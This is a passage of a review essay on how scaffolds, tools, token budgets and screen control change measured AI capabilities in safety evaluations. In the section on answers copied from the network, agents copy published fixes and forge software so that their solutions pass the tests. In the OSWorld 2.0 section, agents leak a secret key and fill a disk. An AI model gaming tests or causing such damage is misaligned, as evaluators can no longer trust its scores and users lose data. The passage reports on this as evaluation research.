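The review included no new experiments and relied on results from the papers that introduced the enhancements. Researchers have an incentive to pick tests on which their own method looks good. The models being compared also sometimes differed in more than compute. Toolformer and GPT-3, for example, had different designs and training data. Where developers had trained the larger model inefficiently, it scored lower than it should have, which made the enhancement look better. The largest of Google's PaLM models had this problem, and asking PaLM models to reason step by step had a CEG of 9 or more on several tests. The estimates were much lower with newer models.

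The log-linear formula can fail badly. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, with a vote among many answers, it gives a CEG of 1,200,000 on competition mathematics but only 12 on a broader science test. Davidson and colleagues regard the larger figure as implausible.

Most gains were also narrow. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, whereas more training compute tends to improve nearly everything, so a CEG of 20 on one test doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute. It also isn't safe to multiply CEGs together. Five enhancements with a CEG of 5 each would multiply to 3,125, but according to the review, the true total for a single task is probably far lower.

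The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has no meaning when a model cannot do the task at all without the tool, which is its worst problem for estimating what missing tools would add. No amount of training compute lets a model without a robot arm synthesise a chemical. The CEG can therefore measure the gain from tools that make a task easier, but not from tools the task requires, which are the ones safety evaluators most want to know about.

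### Later estimates

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, applied the method to newer models. The enhancement was *reasoning training*, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 had this training, unlike its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off as scores approach 100%, instead of a straight line. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1's CEG over GPT-4o was about 9. Estimates across tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle.

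That is similar to many of the 2023 figures, but the improvement appears to be more general, since only about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI checked showed none. Roughly half of the gain for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from letting the model think for longer during the test. Epoch AI had to guess which models were built on which, and it considers the numbers highly uncertain.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimates that enhancements after training improve efficiency about threefold per year, on top of more than tenfold from larger and better initial training. An informal estimate from one company is weak evidence, but if it's roughly right, a year-old test result understates what people can now do with the same model.

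### The dispute over scaffolds

Most agents have acquired a scaffold since 2023, and the debate is now about how much the choice of scaffold matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies SWE-agent as the source of the idea that it matters a great deal. SWE-agent is a coding scaffold whose developers raised scores substantially by redesigning the interface while keeping the model fixed.

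Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among frontier models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. The scaffold controls what goes into the model's context, including what is kept from earlier steps. If a command fails and the scaffold doesn't report it until five steps later, the model spends those steps building on a mistake.

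On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, went from 45.9% to 55.4% when it moved to Claude Code. On a smaller coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They put three models in three scaffolds and gave each combination two attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In that benchmark, an agent has to fix a real bug from a public software project, and hidden tests check the result.

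| Average score of two runs, % (Zhang and colleagues) | Minimal scaffold | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance in a model's scores between scaffolds, averaged over the three models, is 18.48. This is 7.8 times the average variance between models in the same scaffold, which is 2.37. For example, GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, and its scores in the three scaffolds are 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that average, which gives a variance of 29.6.

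Five months later, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold with nothing changed, a step that earlier comparisons had mostly skipped.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of the three scaffolds scored highest with some models. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, where Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons (with 90% confidence intervals). Averaged over those four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with every step. The scaffolds differed most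 in cost. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

### Which scaffolds and which models

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they had similar leaderboard scores, then deliberately built three very different scaffolds. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed commands or compress its context when it grew long. The full one checked every step and could roll back to an earlier state. These choices made a ratio well above 1 nearly certain. Leaving out the minimal scaffold cuts the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they limit their thesis to comparable models on long tasks.

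Liu and Han's scaffolds, by contrast, were all finished products that people use for real work. Even the plain one is competent.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 642 repaired tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using three open-weight models (models anyone can download) in three working scaffolds. One scaffold, Pi, is a coding agent with tools for reading, searching and editing files.

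| Tasks solved, % (Dan and colleagues) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They report that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, but the model explained only 2.7%. The difficulty of the individual task explained 32%, and about 65% was variation between attempts that none of these factors explained. The 0.3% corresponds to scaffolds typically falling about 1.3 points from their common average, and the 2.7% to models falling about 3.9 points from theirs. The 0.3% shouldn't be compared with the quarter of the variance that harnesses accounted for in the medical study by Wang and colleagues, or with the 7.8, without checking what each is a fraction of.

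A fair comparison applies Zhang and colleagues' own calculation to this table. The average variance is then about 3.7 between scaffolds and 16.8 between models, a ratio of 0.22 instead of 7.8. Nearly all of both variances comes from Inkling, and without it each is below 0.5. Two strong models solve more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which leaves little room for a difference to show, so these results are weak evidence about harder work.

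### How much is noise

An agent can solve a bug in one run and fail on it in the next. On the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. A scaffold that is really better at certain tasks should win the same ones again in a second run. They could check this with two models. The same scaffold won the task both times in 5 cases, and the other scaffold won the second time in 7.

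A single run can easily mislead about how much scaffolds differ. In the first run on the 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. When Liu and Han repeated the run, the model scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

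If 10% of outcomes change between identical runs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two runs of 100 tasks will typically differ by √(0.10 × 100), or about 3.2 points. Comparing averages of two runs reduces that to about 2.2 points. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from minimal to full scaffold are far too large to be noise, but the differences of 2.5 to 5 points between models within a scaffold might well be. Pairs of models also swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those six swaps depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

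When a study compares many scaffolds, noise also inflates the gap between the best and the worst. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 office and programming tasks, giving partial credit for partly finished work. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points, but the study ran each combination only once. Other researchers have seen scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by about 1.5 points from run to run. With that much variation, seven identical scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points by chance.

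Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. But it raised the share of tasks completed perfectly by about 2.6 points, so matching scaffolds to models helps somewhat when work has to be entirely right.

### Weak models, bad connections and unlucky pairings

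The tenth model in Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B, is small enough for researchers to run on their own machines. It scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in the Goose scaffold, a 39-point gap that is too large to be noise. Across the ten models, Yao and colleagues found that the higher a model's average score, the less its scores tended to vary between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen).

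That fits with other evidence that weak models gain most from being told how to work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, scaffolds by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by up to 0.423, and a scaffold by GPT-5.4-mini itself still raised it by 0.17. Anthropic's experience with Pokémon FireRed also fits. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game even with extra tools, but Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, finished it with a minimal scaffold that showed it only the screen.

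A stronger model can do some of a scaffold's work unaided, but it needs room to reason to do the rest. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained "student" models to reproduce without a scaffold what a "teacher" did with one. Students of the same size performed worse than their teachers, but larger students, simpler scaffolds and longer written reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's theoretical explanation is that some scaffolds carry out a systematic search, such as looking for a route through a network of one-way streets, while a model that reasons only briefly before answering can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. Under the complexity-theory assumption that NL ⊄ TC⁰, such a model cannot do every search of this kind, however well it is trained.

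Other large effects come from faults in the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the agent was bad at programming.

Their own results include exceptions that look similar. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode left the response cut off. This happened in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but too few to be statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and solved 27 of the 45 both times. So scaffolds can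 have real effects, but their ranking may reverse from one model to another.

Training can cause this too. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run on another.

For an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, the choice between good scaffolds therefore matters fairly little with strong models. This fits METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own simple scaffolds. The serious risk is using a scaffold that is bare, broken or poorly suited to the model, which testing with a second scaffold can catch with little effort. A weak model needs more care, because someone else's scaffold may raise its performance far above the tested score.

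### Adding a tool where there was none

All the scaffolds that Liu and Han compared let the model run commands and edit files, so their comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a model first gets tools.

Once a model has some general tools, removing one may barely affect its performance. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, and in a separate test removed the command line. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks, presumably because the remaining tools could do much of the same work. Extra tools can also lower performance. One example from Zhang and colleagues is an agent from the software company Vercel, whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

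*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured the effect of basic tools separately from that of more elaborate scaffolding. It compared models' single written answers to machine-learning problems with their work in a plain coding-agent session, where they could run code and see the results. It then added scaffolding such as separate planners and teams of workers, which had "a poor and often negative return" for capable models. The plain session added almost nothing for the preview releases of DeepSeek V4 but made a clear difference for the final releases, which had a similar base but much more training as coding agents.

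The paper presents this only as suggestive evidence. If it is correct, an agent loop that does not help an early version of a model may still help the final release a good deal.

The most direct measurement runs the same model on the same questions with and without tools. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) calls the difference in accuracy *tool utility*:

tool utility = accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools.

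Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 56.8% on it without tools and 64.7% with web search, the ability to open web pages, and code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the results. The gain is 7.9 points, or about 200 questions. Some of it may come from a larger token budget, because the set-up with tools also let the model work through up to 3 million tokens. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5, the next generation of model, scored 59.0% without tools two months later, so the gain with tools was more than three times the gain from the newer model.

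The gain was much larger on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 realistic requests about PDF documents. Fable 5 completed 29.8% of them without tools. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the two models, reports 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. A plausible reason is that code can extract exact text and numbers from a file, while a model without tools has to read them from an image of the page. Hard exam questions depend more on the model's own knowledge and reasoning.

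Tool utility also changes as a model improves. When *Tool-to-Self* trained a model to answer questions about images with tools, utility peaked at 6.4 points early in training and then fell to 3.6. The paper interprets the fall as a sign that the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself. The model could learn only the tools' computation this way, because it can't work out from the question facts that a tool has to fetch from outside. A shrinking gap between scores with and without tools can therefore be bad news for safety, if it shrinks because the model no longer needs the tool.

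### Answers copied from the network

Web access, unlike a calculator, complicates the measurement because an agent can download the answer. Most coding benchmarks consist of bugs that somebody has already fixed, and the fix is usually public on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model.

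The 71% does not measure the inflation, because an agent may look up a fix that it could have written itself. Dan and colleagues give a better idea of its size. A frontier model copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them but failed the other 114, which account for nearly 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Some of those failures are due to chance, because agents can fail a task on a repeat attempt even when their access hasn't changed. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of the same benchmark which suggests that chance plays a small part, since blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 of its failures into successes.

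Copying varies a lot between models. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-sharing sites in only 5% of attempts. Closing the network didn't stop every false success. Some agents that couldn't download a piece of software forged a version of it on the test machine, and their solutions passed there. These solutions failed when the researchers moved the agents' changes to a clean machine and regraded them.

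Whether looking up an answer should count depends on what real task the test represents. If a criminal wants to use a software flaw already described online, an agent that finds the description has helped. But evaluators usually use solved problems as a substitute for unsolved ones, such as a flaw nobody has found yet, where the agent will have no answer to copy. Counting copied answers then overstates the agent's ability. Cutting off the network altogether may understate it, because a real user's agent could read manuals and look up error messages.

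When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, it left the web on but blocked sites known to discuss the questions. It then had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Claude Mythos Preview had found it on such a site. This method keeps the legitimate uses of the web but may miss answers copied from a site that nobody thought to block. For coding tasks, an evaluator can run the agent both offline and with a filtered connection, then read the transcripts of the tasks the agent solved only when connected.

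## How much of a model's ability is hidden by limits on computing?

Evaluators decide how many tokens an agent can use before they stop it. This token budget is an affordance, like a browser or a command line, but it is easier to overlook, and outsiders can raise it just by paying for more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked 61 published sources on how testers had run five well-known benchmarks and found that 42 did not report a token budget.

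### What a bigger budget pays for

A total token budget includes what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent normally rereads its history before every action. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 100 actions use 10 million tokens, so budgets that seem large can run out soon.

Evaluators can use tokens *serially*, on one long attempt, or *in parallel*, on several shorter, independent ones. If a hacking task takes 12 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million tokens will all fail, while a single attempt with 20 million may succeed. But if the task depends on having the right idea at the start, ten fresh starts are more likely to succeed than one long attempt that began with the wrong idea.

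A long attempt eventually outgrows the model's context. *Context compaction* deals with this by replacing older history with a summary that the model writes. Most tests stop at the first answer, but evaluators can also allow *repeated submission*, which lets an agent hand in an answer and keep working.

If evaluators record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, they can plot the success rate against the token budget. If the curve is flat at the end, more tokens used in the same way would probably add little. If it is still rising, some of the failures are attempts that the evaluators cut short, and the final score is only a lower bound.

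### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. The oldest was Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and the newest was GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The researchers added existing UK AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

On the main benchmarks, every model worked in the same simple scaffold. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens (50 or 100 million for hacking), and compaction began when the context passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could submit up to 999 answers, though a second model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. In half the attempts, the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the system had saved the answer.

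The table compares scores at the largest budget testers usually allow with scores at the new limit. The last column gives the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | New limit | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
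| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little room to improve on the two software benchmarks with budgets above the usual ones. For TerminalBench that seems too pessimistic, because the new limit was only slightly above the usual one and all six models were still improving when they reached it. The gain per tenfold increase in budget was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, although 7.3 to 10 million is a narrow range for estimating that rate.

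The researchers counted a curve as levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. By this rule, all ten models tested on short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving for longer. However, FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so one or two of them can change the result.

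Some of these gains depend on generous scoring, which counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Telling the agent which answers were wrong also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker gets such feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone asking a hard biology question usually doesn't get it.

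The researchers also calculated scores for splitting the largest budget across ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by less than 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt. A safety test that gives a recent model many short attempts may therefore miss what the model can do in one long attempt.

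### From two hours to fourteen

UK AISI normally stops its hacking exercises at 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives two reasons for this low limit: it keeps results comparable over time, and without it the best models solve so many tasks that there are too few failures to calculate a time horizon.

Two months later, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8% of the exercises only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some exercises took as many as 50 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

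The 14-hour estimate is shaky. In May, the longest exercise in the suite would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six would have taken one eight hours or more. Unless UK AISI had added longer exercises by July, the estimate is longer than any exercise it used.

Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so for models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend became 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every three months. A forecast from low-budget scores would therefore underestimate how fast time horizons grow.

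Success rates in these exercises rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points each time the budget doubles. If the pattern continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

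Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) that a model tends to solve a given task within a fairly narrow range of budgets. The overall curve still looks smooth because different tasks come within reach at different budgets. This also explains why short attempts are a poor substitute for long ones.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

The tokens an agent needs increase with the time a skilled person needs. UK AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises, and found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. It describes the relationship as a power law,

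tokens = c × (human time)^α,

with α between about 0.7 and 1.0. Here c is the number of tokens for a task of one hour, if human time is in hours.

If c is 1 million tokens, a ten-hour task needs between 10^0.7 and 10¹ million tokens, or 5 to 10 million. Under a limit of 2.5 million, an agent can finish tasks of up to about 2.5 to 4 hours, but it fails every ten-hour task regardless of its skill. The evaluator sees good results on short tasks and bad results on long ones, just as they would if the model were really weak at long tasks.

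The exact exponent deserves some caution. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. With α at 1, an hour-long task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many. The examples would fit better if the exponent described human time as a function of tokens. The data also cover only tasks that some agent solved, so they leave out any that needed too many tokens to finish within the limits.

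Human time is a much poorer guide to how many tokens an agent will need on an individual task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with the tokens agents used on 500 software bugs and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. About 11% of the bugs rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average bug rated at under 15 minutes. This doesn't contradict UK AISI's result, which covers a far wider range of task lengths and counts only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. However, human time alone is not a sound basis for setting each task's budget.

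### "The Last Ones"

The clearest case of a computing limit hiding an ability is a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI calls "The Last Ones". The agent starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another, and UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders.

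No model that UK AISI tested completed the attack until it had at least 30 million tokens, 12 times the limit for the short exercises. With up to 100 million tokens, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in one in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

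UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt like this, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made much less progress. Almost any attacker could afford the token budget that made the difference.

Extra tokens don't always get a model further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off well short of the end, apparently because it lacked the ability to continue. Even then, AISI points out, it isn't possible to tell from the record of a run whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the second problem.

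### Where more tokens do not help

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. Agents can't check their answers this way on HealthBench, and models sometimes reached a good answer and then made it worse. Splitting the token budget into ten attempts produced better medical answers, but only if somebody could pick out the best one.

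Checking is not enough if the agent is committed to the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained other models. With easier goals, extra tokens clearly improved the results, mostly early on. When the goal was a high score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest, about 14 million more tokens brought one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agents kept refining the strategy they had started with.

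*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that in very long attempts, after the first few compactions, an agent improves no faster than it would by starting afresh each time and keeping the best result. Expert programmers in the same contests improved faster, presumably because they learned from their earlier attempts. The newer models' success with single long attempts on FrontierMath may not conflict with this finding, since 10 million tokens can cover as few as a hundred actions and might involve hardly any compaction.

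*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that extra computing eventually stopped improving performance in every generation of models it examined, but that the largest useful compute budget kept growing. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a budget that was enough last year is still enough.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and only sometimes by using fewer tokens. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

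### What it costs to find out

At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average. Five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model, which a government institute can afford. Longer tasks can cost far more. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard requires 90 attempts per model, so a full test would cost $234,000 if every attempt cost that much, though most are presumably much cheaper. Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

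Tests that use less compute can answer some questions. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would become able to do, and that is what a safety evaluator most needs to know.

A July 2026 note from METR compares ways of including cost in the result. If an agent's score levels off at a low budget, one score at a fixed budget is enough. If the score keeps rising, evaluators should report how much it improves with each increase in spending. They can also compare the agent with people by measuring its *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a human with the same amount of money.

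METR (2026) compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with contestants suggested that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000, where the horizon is the budget above which people achieve more than agents for the same money. The horizon can't be measured once agents do better than people at every budget.

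For dangerous abilities, a dollar figure is useful because evaluators can compare it with what a criminal or a government could spend. Human costs would be harder to obtain, since few people will say what it costs them to break into a network.

METR's note also raises a problem with estimating low-budget scores from the early part of a long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and agents may too. An agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens might skip some checks and finish, while one with 50 million might still be exploring at that point. The low-budget score would be too low, and the gain from the larger budget would look bigger than it is. METR doesn't know how large this effect is. Evaluators could measure it by rerunning the tasks with the smaller budget and telling the agent the limit in advance.

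## What changes when a model can operate a computer or a robot?

A larger token budget lets an agent do more with the tools it already has, while screen control is a single new tool that gives it access to most of the software people use.

### How a model works a screen

Suppose an agent has to enter an expense claim on a company's old website. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model answers with an action written as text, such as a click 640 pixels from the left and 412 from the top. The scaffold moves the pointer there, clicks, waits a few seconds and takes a new screenshot. This one shows a form with the cursor in the first box, so the model's next action is to type a name. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches its step limit.

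A computer-use agent runs the same loop as a command-line agent, but it clicks instead of issuing commands and reads screenshots instead of printed results. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) point out in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that this loop works with any program that has a display and responds to a mouse and keyboard.

A command-line agent can operate a program only if the program accepts typed commands or has an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that other programs can send to it. Old company systems often offer neither, but they all have a screen, because people have to use them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that the model can work across websites, desktop apps and "internal tools without APIs". Once an agent can use a screen, the list of tools its developer connected no longer shows an evaluator everything the agent can reach.

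### From 12% to 86% on short tasks

The best-known test of screen control is XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks, such as editing documents and managing files, on a working desktop computer. When the lab released it in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%. XLANG Lab later fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark and called the new version OSWorld-Verified.

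By August 2026, the best models scored well above the human figure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings, lists one system at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, using only the screen, at 86.0%.

That doesn't quite make them better than people at using computers, because the human figure comes from the original tasks, before the repairs. Epoch AI also found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and that an agent can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with commands and Python scripts. About 10% of OSWorld tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid. If most of those errors remain, the top scores are already close to the highest an agent could get without cheating.

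### Longer tasks and unfinished work

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one of these tasks, the agent files a reimbursement claim on an old web portal. It must read the company's policy, match emailed receipts to bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. An email that changes the claim may arrive while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another model.

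Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. *Full completion* counts only the tasks where an agent passes every checkpoint, while the *partial score* is the average share of the credit that the agent earns.

| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion, % | Partial score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's developers | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4 | 68.3 |
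| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7 | 77.9 |

These rows are only roughly comparable. Steel.dev, which tracks the results, warns that testers have used different graders and versions of the tasks. Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks when Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran the test. It completed 39.6% when Anthropic ran it with a newer set of tasks and several fixes to the set-up and grading. The gap between those two scores is nearly four times the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own tests.

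The latest figures, from November 2026, are for Claude Fable 5.2 and cover only the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a partial score of 89.3% and gives no figure for full completion. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the same tasks and 77.9% on the older version, so five or six points of the apparent rise from 77.9% to 89.3% come from the change of test.

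Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9% can sound more impressive than its work was, because it earned full credit on 41.7% of the tasks. On the other 58.3%, it earned about 62% of the credit ((77.9 − 41.7)/58.3). How much an evaluator should worry about this half-finished work depends on who could finish it. An agent attacking a network alone fails if it misses one essential step, but a criminal working with it may be able to supply that step.

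Fable 5.1 may also be more capable than its score suggests, because Anthropic left the model's safeguards on and gave it zero for any task in which they intervened.

The models that XLANG Lab tested in June did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking, and didn't check their work. These were bigger problems than basic clicking and coding. Each model spent less than 7% of its effort fixing its own mistakes.

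Some agents also did damage while working on their tasks. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still in it. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk.

### Access, training and scaffolds

Every model in these comparisons had a screen, including the one that scored 12% in 2024, so a change in access can't explain the rise since then. But the screen now adds far more to a model's score. It added at most 12 points for the best model of 2024, since that was its entire score. By Epoch AI's count, an agent with only a terminal could complete perhaps 45% of the original tasks. Fable 5 scored 86%, so the screen added about 40 points. This estimate is rough because a resourceful agent might script more of the tasks than Epoch AI did.

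Most of the rise probably came from training. Early agents had trouble clicking on the right spot, and developers helped them by drawing marks over the buttons or using a second model to locate the target. Aggarwal and Welleck describe how training made these aids unnecessary. A program stores the positions of its buttons, so developers can automatically produce large numbers of screenshots labelled with the correct positions. They also built practice environments for reinforcement learning, which set tasks and check the results. Models now write the coordinates of a click as ordinary text. XLANG Lab attributes most of the leading models' success on OSWorld-Verified to large collections of recordings of people doing tasks.

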